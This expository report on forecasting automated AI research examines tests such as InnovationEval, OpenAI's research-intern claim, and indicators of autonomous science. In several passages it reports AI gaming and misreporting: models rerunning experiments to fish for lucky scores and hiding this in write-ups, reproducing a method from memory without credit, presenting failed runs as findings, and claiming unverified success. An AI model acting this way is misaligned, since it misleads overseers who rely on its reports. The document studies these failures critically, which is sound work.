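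Repeatedly measuring what AI systems can do with the same test would have been more useful. The tournament gives some support for this. Across the 38 questions that could be scored by 2025, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Assuming no change worked well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was probably slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than continuing the trend.

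## What do discoveries elsewhere say about automating AI research?

A discovery in another field is good evidence about automated AI research only where work in that field resembles AI research. AI research is like mathematics in that a computer can run the tests, and like biology in that the tests can be expensive and hard to interpret. Several groups have measured what AI contributes to AI research. Their results are more direct evidence than discoveries in other fields, and they suggest that AI now does much of the work while people still decide what to work on.

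### Five features compared

| Feature | Mathematics | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and cost of testing | A computer can check a formal proof cheaply | Experiments take days to years, plus staff and materials | Minutes for a tiny model, thousands of chip-hours for a large one |
| Clarity of success | A proof is valid or it isn't | Measurements can be clear while their meaning is disputed | Scores are clear, but luck affects them |
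| Need for computing power | Modest for most results | Modest for analysis, as the laboratory is usually the limit | High, because the experiments themselves use it |
| Choice of problem | Long public lists of open problems | People choose among many possible questions | Many known scores to beat, but few guides to which new ideas matter |
| Access to private knowledge | Most of what a prover needs is in print | Unpublished data and laboratory know-how matter | Companies keep many of their best methods secret |

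Automation has advanced fastest in fields where a machine can read, repeat and easily verify the results, according to the survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026). By that standard, AI research should be easy to automate, because its experiments are computer programs. An agent can train a tiny model, read the score and try again within minutes.

But companies want improvements that work on their largest models, and a change that helps a tiny model may not help a large one. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, lists sample tasks in which one run takes between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. At $2 an hour, the longest would cost about $42,000. OpenAI's 4,000 attempts at open mathematics problems may have cost $400,000 to $4 million, which would pay for only about 10 to 100 runs of that length.

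*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck for the automated research agents it tested.

Unlike a Lean check of a proof, which gives the same result every time, a benchmark score changes slightly when the same model is retrained. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, make a worthless method look about 1.5 points better than it is.

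Because leading AI companies keep research secret, an agent working outside them may spend weeks rediscovering something they already use. An agent inside one of these companies can read the company's code and records of failed experiments. That access makes the agent more useful, but it also makes it harder for others to judge how much the agent worked out for itself.

### Which past cases transfer?

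AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is the most direct evidence about automating AI research, because it was itself AI research. The AI Scientist's papers, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), are also AI research, but their experiments were small and there is no sign that they improved a leading model.

The mathematical results of 2026 are good evidence about one part of AI research, inventing algorithms. A model that can combine ideas from distant fields to prove a theorem can probably do something similar when designing an algorithm. But a proof rarely settles whether a training method will work on a large model, so someone has to train the model to find out.

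Slow laboratory work limited Adam and Eve, but AI research doesn't need wet-lab experiments. The most common reason for downgrading a discovery claim, that somebody had already found the result, doesn't apply either, because a company whose agent rediscovers a forgotten technique gets the same improvement as if the technique were new. Much of the argument about A-Lab's compounds or Claude's enzyme system is therefore irrelevant to this forecast, though it matters a great deal to the scientists involved.

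EURISKO is still relevant despite its age. One of its heuristics raised its own rating by taking credit for other concepts, and any agent that works towards a higher score could do something similar.

### Can models invent a training method?

Epoch AI directly tested whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat. They had no internet access.

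Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the useful parts from older methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). It mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used these agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time they saved.

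These results are hard to reconcile with ScientistTwo's 80% success rate at beating published methods. The difference may be partly because Epoch AI chose models that had not been exposed to the answer, while ScientistTwo's model may have been. InnovationEval is therefore the better test of invention, but it has covered only one problem so far, and a different paper might have been easier to match.

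Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and they still fell short of SDPO's score. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

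### Epoch AI's staff tasks

Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. People graded the output against the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

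*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, so anyone relying on the index would have missed this difference.

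The November failures were mostly due to poor judgement. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide when it has finished. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A result can score fairly high and still be useless, as an example from October shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Adam made a similar mistake with the BCY1 gene when it misinterpreted sound measurements.

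The finding that no model met the standard on any task slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove every task that a model masters, models will always fail the remaining tasks, so the list of removed tasks is as informative as the scores.

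### Why effort is not progress

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, is the most detailed account from inside a company. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the ratio means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. This total includes agents that run at the same time and agents started by other agents. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding an important bug, and a slow agent adds more than a fast one doing the same job.

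Other figures in the account come closer to measuring results, but each has a weakness. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since records began in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. They asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding advice sessions, which suggests that agents had taken over some real work. Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but over the last six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

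Even a large saving on one kind of work may not speed up a project much. Suppose a project takes ten days, with six for coding, two for waiting for training runs and two for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Instant coding would still leave four days of work and waiting, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck.

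### The programmers who felt faster

OpenAI also says that many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. A randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), is a good reason not to rely on such impressions.

Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

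METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the work on which AI helped most. Some programmers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

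The original slowdown is very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable. The trial is still useful because it measured the gap between the programmers' perceived and actual change in speed, which was 39 percentage points. Researchers at AI companies may judge their own speed better than those programmers did, but nobody has published a similar trial of them. Recruiting people for one may now be difficult, as it was for the follow-up.

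### Algorithms and computing power

How much automated researchers could achieve depends partly on where AI progress comes from. Automating the work of inventing algorithms could make a large difference if progress comes mostly from better algorithms, but it would matter less if progress comes mostly from bigger computers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of the totals had typically been too high.

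Kaplan nevertheless called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms work. Counts of the operations used to train a finished model usually omit the experiments that led to its design. If a company had ten times as many automated researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher could run only a tenth as many experiments. They would have to choose better experiments, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that models are still weak at this.

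Events at OpenAI in August support Kaplan's view of computing power. The company restricted its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to training experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to work on other models, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

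### Three forecasts that people merge

In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that some observers see the growing use of AI inside AI companies as evidence that full automation is coming. That inference treats three forecasts as one, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The forecast that AI will do most research tasks is the closest to coming true. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code, according to a headline relayed by Linford (2026) in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*. OpenAI's agents log more hours than its staff. But counts of lines or hours don't distinguish routine work from decisive work.

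It is harder to tell how much AI speeds up progress. METR (2026) points out that reports of AI's contributions favour successes. Forecasters could instead check whether new models' capabilities are growing faster, but they would have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and additional computing power. This evidence also comes late, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists.

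There is less evidence that AI can set the direction of research than that it can do the other parts. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the text its agents produce. This fits OpenAI's account, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence because one sentence can cancel a project.

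Evidence from political science suggests that choosing research questions is a separate skill from designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading scholar in the field. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a claim, from an analysis of "experimental research taste", that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The two results may differ because "taste" can mean choosing the next experiment in a project or choosing the project itself, and the first is easier to test.

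### The AI Futures Project's forecast and its critics

The first of the AI Futures Project's main milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update brought the group's dates forward only slightly.

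The November update by Lifland and colleagues made a much larger change, bringing the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would replace even the best people, forward to 2027. Before the update, the author with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

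The sharpest published criticism is of an earlier version of the group's model, which relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The forecast depended heavily on whether each doubling of this length would be easier to achieve than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this assumption could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It recommended using direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work, and its own simpler model predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. That model treats research taste and software engineering as one skill, which is a drawback if taste is the bottleneck.

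This criticism applies less to the November forecast, which relies mainly on METR's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic. But that estimate comes from one company, where people were still choosing the direction. To extrapolate from it to a Superhuman AI Researcher, a forecaster has to assume that the judgement Epoch AI found missing will improve about as fast as the skills models already have. Epoch AI's top score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month, which suggests that it might if the two rounds are comparable, but judgement could also lag by several years.

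Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. That estimate is for an earlier deadline and predates most of 2026's evidence, so it doesn't conflict with a forecast of late 2027, though some treat it as a rebuttal. METR's date of 2032 does conflict with that forecast, by about five years. Either late 2027 or 2032 would leave planners little time to prepare.

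### Has OpenAI built its research intern?

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It declared that it had met the first goal on time. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, identified GPT-6 Astra as the intern he had wanted.

OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is plausible by that definition, even with frequent human intervention, because interns need supervision. A supervisor would probably have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the pilot experiment. But OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the result. Its figure for human intervention covers tasks of four to eight hours, much less than a few days.

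The intern goal is part of the forecast about research tasks, so meeting it on time is decent evidence that OpenAI can predict how quickly agents will take over well-defined work. It is much weaker evidence that agents will soon choose what to work on.

OpenAI's March 2028 goal, which remains open, is a system that works under human supervision to advance AI and its alignment. The company says it is making strong progress. This is arguably a lower bar than the Superhuman AI Researcher, since a company could keep its best people and still have an automated researcher in OpenAI's sense. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive before March 2028. OpenAI has not said how much supervision would be too much, so people could disagree about whether the same system meets its goal.

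## Which indicators would signal autonomous AI science?

A good indicator of autonomous science appears when a machine has carried out the important steps of a discovery, including choosing the problem, without human choices or repairs. It should also have been absent from past claims that misled people. Many familiar signs were present in those claims. For example, an autonomous discovery would probably be announced, but so were the answers to ten Erdős problems that OpenAI's model had only looked up.

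We can use history to test indicators properly only against false claims. No machine has yet, beyond dispute, chosen an important problem, solved it and recognised what the answer meant, so we cannot measure how often an indicator would appear in a true case. The nine candidates below also draw heavily on the study of past failures, so they will probably perform better on those failures than on new ones.

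### Problems, criteria and attempts

The most telling indicator would be a system that chooses its own research problems well. A tester could give the system a whole field and a budget but no list of open questions. Specialists would then rank its proposals alongside proposals from working scientists, without knowing which were which. A few years later, the tester could check which questions had led to useful results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment on a smaller part of this skill. AI systems were given two research ideas, rather than asked to propose their own, and predicted which would score better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts.

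This indicator was missing from both the Erdős claim of October 2025 and the much better mathematics of 2026, because people had posed the problems. AM set its own tasks in the 1970s, but few of its concepts were significant, so the quality of the choices matters as much as who makes them. A company could fake good judgement by running its system on a thousand topics and publicising the one where its choice looked inspired. It could also train the system on lists of problems that people already consider important.

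Another candidate indicator is a question and a definition of success that scientists fix before the system starts, with a timestamp from an outside registry. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) audits 24 research systems and recommends registering hypotheses this way. A-Lab's builders listed their targets in advance, but they explained what they meant by "novel" only after critics challenged the word. If they had registered a definition, readers could have seen at once that "novel" did not mean new to science.

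Registering predictions doesn't help when the right answer is already known. When Penadés tested Google's co-scientist, he knew the correct answer, and most of the pieces were already in print. Registration also suits planned tests better than accidental findings, such as the repeats that Claude's agents noticed during a side investigation. A team can still register its explanation of an accidental finding before running the experiment that checks it. The obvious way to cheat is to register hundreds of predictions and mention only the ones that come true, so the registry has to publish the whole list.

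The success rate over all attempts, including failures that nobody announced, makes the selection of results visible. Feng and colleagues set a good example by reporting that Aletheia had answered 13 of 700 problems in the intended sense. About two thirds of the systems that Ding and colleagues audited came with an account of how people had selected the results.

The count has to come from a log, because an agent's own summary may be wrong. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks without verified evidence for any. *RIDAR* (2026), a method for auditing the work of research agents, includes a check that the abstract and conclusions report unfavourable results and unfinished runs.

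A full count of attempts would have made the AI Scientist's workshop paper easier to judge, since Sakana's staff had picked the three submissions from a larger number. It would not have revealed the problem with A-Lab, which was what its builders counted as success. They had openly reported how many targets they missed. A company can also inflate its success rate by choosing easy problems, leaving out trial runs or counting a thousand tries as one attempt.

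### Records and prior art

A full provenance record would let an outsider see who made each important choice. King wants readers to be able to trace a conclusion back through the statistics, raw measurements and samples to the decision to run the experiment. He also wants physical evidence of each step. A log entry stating that a robot dispensed 100 microlitres is weaker evidence than a reading from a balance. For work done entirely on computers, Ding and colleagues ask for the prompts, the model, its outputs, every use of a tool, and the seed, a number that lets others repeat the program's random choices.

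Such records are still uncommon. Twenty of the 24 systems came with their code, but only nine came with seeds or logs of what the system did. Aletheia's eigenweights result does have a record, a short and clear "human-AI interaction card" that links to the full text. The card lists three questions from a person, each about a different family of mathematical groups, and a correct answer to each.

Two outsiders could test how good a record is by separately using it to decide whether a person or the machine made each decisive choice, then comparing their answers. Published descriptions would probably do badly on this test. When a second reader re-rated the autonomy of ten of the systems from their abstracts, the new ratings matched the first reader's for only five.

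A good record also shows whether results changed the system's hypotheses or plans. Nine of the 24 audited systems fed results into their next step. In seven of them, an internal score only triggered another run, and in an eighth, the developers claimed a feedback loop without showing how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020, used physical measurements to choose its next experiment, and it was not built on a language model. Robin, which was not in the audit, came closer to this than most language-model systems.

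A record of the co-scientist test would have shown that the system received the 2023 paper about viral tails along with the question. But a record can't show what a model learned in training or prevent a wrong interpretation. Adam's builders kept detailed records, and Adam still misinterpreted the BCY1 gene. The easiest way to game a record is to start it late, after people have spent weeks finding out which questions work. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians, like companies, have a motive to exaggerate, because they get more publicity if they overstate how much AI contributed to their work.

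Researchers have begun to measure how well automated searches for prior art test whether an idea is new. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised published papers as 380 new proposals and gave them to eight novelty checks, most of them from AI research systems. They also submitted 400 machine-generated ideas that did not appear in the earlier papers supplied and that researchers later carried out at least in part. A good check should reject the disguised papers and pass the new ideas. The table shows results for six of the eight checks.

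| Novelty check | Disguised copies passed | New ideas passed |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 3% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 3% | 96% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 5% | 61% |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 0% | 48% |
| ResearchAgent | 11% | 1.5% |
| ScholarEval | 100% | 100% |

New ideas were about 29 times as likely as copies to pass ClaimNov. The two were equally likely to pass ScholarEval, and copies were more likely than new ideas to pass ResearchAgent. The comparison is a little unfair to ScholarEval and ResearchAgent, because Liu and colleagues had to choose pass marks for them. Liu and colleagues also built ClaimNov, and they tested the checks only on AI research.

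Beel and colleagues had found that the first AI Scientist labelled well-established techniques as new, but in this test it made the opposite mistake, rejecting about half of the new ideas. It caught every copy, probably because Liu and colleagues gave it at most 20 papers to compare with each copy, including the original. In normal use, the AI Scientist had to find the relevant papers itself with keyword searches. Finding the right paper may therefore be harder than recognising it.

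A literature search can't find unpublished work, so a company has to ask people about it. Before announcing a result, it could describe the finding in confidence to the specialist groups most likely to have seen it and ask them for any dated drafts. Anthropic could have done this with Mestre's group before announcing Claude's enzyme system. Trust would be a problem, however. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre has said he will stop using Claude.

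A careful search of published and unpublished work would have prevented both the Erdős claim and the claim that MatterGen's tantalum compound was new. But such a search can't show how the machine arrived at a result, and a company can get around it by renaming an old idea or by defining the claim so narrowly that no earlier paper matches.

### Results in other people's hands

Independent replication is a common way to test whether a result is true. King distinguishes repeating an experiment under the same conditions from reproducing it with a different operator, laboratory or instrument. His group tested claims from the cancer literature using the robot Eve, two teams and different breast-cancer cells. The group found significant evidence that 43 claims were repeatable, but only 22 were reproducible when conditions changed. King also warns that laboratories sharing faulty software may all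 reproduce the same error.

To test a claim of autonomy, outsiders need to repeat the process as well as the result. They could give the same system the same brief and see whether it made a comparable discovery without the original team. Haase did something similar by partially reconstructing AM, and found that its most impressive step worked only once. Replicating only the result can mislead, because any competent laboratory could make MatterGen's compound again without learning that it was not new. A company could also make success easier by choosing a friendly laboratory and sending it the original code and materials.

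A longer version of this test would check whether a system keeps producing good results after its builders leave. The tester would freeze the software, give it to outside scientists for a year, and count what they found each month. AM and EURISKO would not have done well, because AM soon ran short of good concepts and EURISKO depended on Lenat's checks every morning.

However, the new users may take over the builders' work. People who had no part in making AlphaEvolve can get results from it, but some of them spent months writing its scoring programs. A company could also help quietly by supplying support engineers or updating the software during the trial, so the tester would have to log every contact with the company.

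Use by other scientists shows that a result matters to people with no stake in the system. The best measure is how often other groups rely on the result in their own experiments, proofs or products, excluding the builders' collaborators and papers that cite it only to dispute it. GNoME's millions of crystals had seen little such use by 2024, when Cheetham and Seshadri looked for useful new compounds among them. AlphaFold 2 is used very widely, although people chose its problem and designed its method. Use is therefore evidence of importance but only weak evidence of autonomy. Citation counts will also become easier to inflate as AI systems write more papers.

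### Taking the help away

The most direct test of autonomy is to run the system many times, each time leaving out something that people normally supply, such as hints in the prompt, selected papers, cleaned data or the final choice of results. If performance collapses without one of these, that human contribution was essential.

Wren unintentionally tested whether a program could make Swanson's best-known discovery, the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, without human help. When the program wasn't given fish oil as a hint, it ranked the link below more than a thousand other ideas, so it is hard to credit a computer with the original discovery. The second First Proof batch removed human help from only one step of research, finding the proof.

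In a related comparison, Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly to Gemini Deep Think, which lacks Aletheia's full arrangement of generator, verifier and reviser. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice as much computing. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had solved, but it shows how a tester can separate one contribution from another.

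A system can need no help because its task is small. Three of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues audited had no disclosed human intervention, and two of those three only review papers. Developers can also provide their help before the run begins. Anthropic's staff did little during Claude's protein-design campaign, but they had written a very long prompt beforehand. A fair test would remove expert advice from both the prompt and the run.

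### The back-test

For each indicator, the middle column of the table gives a misleading or inflated past claim that lacked it. The last column gives a past case that had it, or easily could have, without being autonomous science.

| Indicator | Claim that lacked it | Case that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The system chose the problem | OpenAI's ten "solved" Erdős problems | AM set its own tasks |
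| Question and criteria fixed beforehand | A-Lab's "novel" compounds | The co-scientist's answer about viral tails |
| All attempts reported | The AI Scientist's workshop paper | A-Lab reported 41 successes from 58 targets |
| Full provenance record | Reports that the co-scientist did a decade's work in two days | Adam's mistake about BCY1 |
| Search for prior art | MatterGen's tantalum compound | Claude's enzyme system, if Mestre's drafts match and the search covers only published work |
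| Independent replication | AM's step from collections to numbers | MatterGen's compound, which others could make again |
| Results sustained without the builders | EURISKO's tournament wins | AlphaEvolve, with users writing the scoring programs |
| Use by other scientists | GNoME's crystals | AlphaFold 2 |
| Performance without human help | The fish oil discovery, when credited to a program | AM's unguided runs |

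Every indicator has an entry in the last column, so none is sufficient alone. AM appears there twice, for choosing its own tasks and for running without guidance. These two indicators show only that a program is independent, although they sound the most like autonomy. Evidence that the results are new and worth having is also necessary.

### Four weak signals

Benchmark scores usually come from tasks that people chose and prepared. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks for AI research mostly cover software engineering, with little on generating or prioritising ideas. Scores can also depend on trivial details. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the format of a prompt moved a score by as much as 76 points. A rising score on a fixed test is useful evidence about ability, though not about who chose the problem, and forecasters who ignored such trends did badly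 in 2026.

The number of papers a system writes is even less informative, because systems can now produce them so easily. The scoring scheme in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives full marks for "autonomy and completion" to a system that produces a complete paper that compiles, without human intervention. The scheme separately scores whether the results come from real experiments, and the paper calls for a strict review alongside it. The autonomy score alone shows only that a system can produce a document unaided, so quoting it as evidence of scientific ability would be misleading.

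Peer reviewers normally see only the finished paper, not the papers people discarded or the choices they made along the way, so acceptance is weak evidence of autonomy even when the review is good. Automated review is even weaker evidence because it overrates papers written by language models, according to work that Ding and colleagues cite.

Companies have a conflict of interest when they announce results from systems they sell, and they tend to call a system a discoverer when "tool" might be more accurate. But an announcement is often the first sign of a real advance, so it is a good reason to look for the stronger indicators. Most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 held up in their first weeks, and someone who ignored them because of the company's false claim a year earlier would have missed a great deal.

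The mistake behind all four is presenting strength on one measure as if it were strength on the others, which *AutoResearch AI* calls "authority borrowing". For example, a novel paper can be wrong, a correct paper can be trivial, and in either case a person may have made every important decision.

### How far should one indicator move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new claim describes autonomous science. The forecaster then finds an indicator that appears in 80% of true cases and 40% of false ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates.

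Out of 1,000 similar claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. The indicator would appear in 80 of the true ones and 360 of the false ones. So 80 of the 440 claims with the indicator would be true, and the forecaster's probability should rise from 10% to 18%.

If only 5% of false claims had the indicator, it would appear in 45 of them instead of 360. Of the 125 claims with the indicator, 80 would then be true, so the probability would rise to 64%.

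In general, the new odds of a hypothesis are its starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

| Seen in true cases | Seen in false cases | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 to 9 | 22% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 16 to 9 | 64% |

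The middle row shows that making an indicator perfectly sensitive barely helps if it is also common in false cases. Finding an indicator that is rare in false cases helps much more, and the back-test is useful for this even though it contains no undisputed true case.

Forecasters should not multiply the ratios of indicators that share a cause. Two independent indicators, each with a ratio of 16, would give odds of 256 to 9, or 97%. But AM both chose its own tasks and ran without guidance because Lenat had designed it to work through an agenda by itself. A forecaster who knew one of these facts would have learned little from the other. If the second indicator always accompanies the first, the probability stays at 64%, the same as with the first alone.

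If a company's report of all its attempts, its provenance record and its evidence that its system works without help all come from one log that the company controls, a single omission from that log could make all three wrong. A replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence than a fourth report from the same log.

### If autonomy is a matter of degree

One objection is that autonomy in science is a matter of degree, so there is no distinct state of "autonomous science" to detect. Published scales disagree in a way that supports this. *AutoResearch AI* places the AI Scientist at level 2 of a scale that ends at 4 because people still verify its work, while Ding and colleagues place it at level 4 of a scale that ends at 5 because its results feed back into its next step.

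The objection is right about single labels, but most of the indicators can be quantities. A tester can report how many decisive choices people made per discovery, or how much a system's performance drops when each kind of help is removed. A forecaster can then ask a precise question, such as whether a system will make a publishable discovery by 2028 with no human choice between the naming of a field and the finished paper. The calculation above works for any threshold the forecaster sets before seeing the evidence.

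### If laboratories keep the evidence secret

The companies closest to automating AI research have good commercial reasons to hide how they do it. Chan and colleagues suggest that these companies report sensitive measures in confidence to outside auditors or governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. An auditor could inspect logs, count attempts and watch the system run without human help, without revealing the method. Confidential reporting would work less well for measuring whether other scientists use a result, because they can't use one they have never seen.

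Secrecy also makes a missing indicator weaker evidence against a claim. In the example with a ratio of 16, the absence of the indicator would normally lower the probability from 10% to about 2%. If companies disclosed the indicator only half the time, whether or not the claim was true, its absence would lower the probability only to about 6%. A disclosed indicator would still raise it to 64%. Companies are more likely to disclose favourable evidence, so outsiders should trust a favourable disclosure somewhat less and an auditor's report somewhat more.

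### Early and confirming indicators

The most practical objection is that certainty may come too late. Critics challenged A-Lab's claim within four months, but the correction did not appear until 2026, more than two years after the original paper. A company whose AI had begun doing its research could have trained several new models in that time.

Some indicators can be available within days or weeks. They include blind rankings of the problems a system chooses, results on questions fixed beforehand, the success rate over all attempts, and performance without human help. A company that keeps its provenance record as the work proceeds can also show early whether people are making fewer of the decisions. Searching the literature for prior art is quick too.

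Other indicators take months or years but are better for confirming that a discovery was real, new and important. These are independent replication, sustained results without the builders' involvement, use by other scientists and the search for unpublished work. The delay depends on the field. The proof checker Lean can check a proof much faster than a laboratory can find out what an enzyme does.

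Forecasters can raise their probability a little on early evidence and lower it again if the evidence fails, so they don't need to wait for confirmation. Companies and governments have a harder problem because they must decide when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Anthropic has published measures of AI's role in its research but has not proposed values that would trigger limits. It adds that the rate of defects in AI-written work, a commonly suggested measure, is a lagging indicator because people find the defects only after the work is in use.

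Early signals justify steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as repeating a test on fresh problems or letting an auditor read the logs. Steps that take more time and resources can wait for confirmation, unless waiting is itself dangerous. For both kinds of step, it helps to choose the threshold in advance. For instance, a company could commit to an outside audit as soon as specialists have rated its system's research questions as highly as their own in two blind comparisons.
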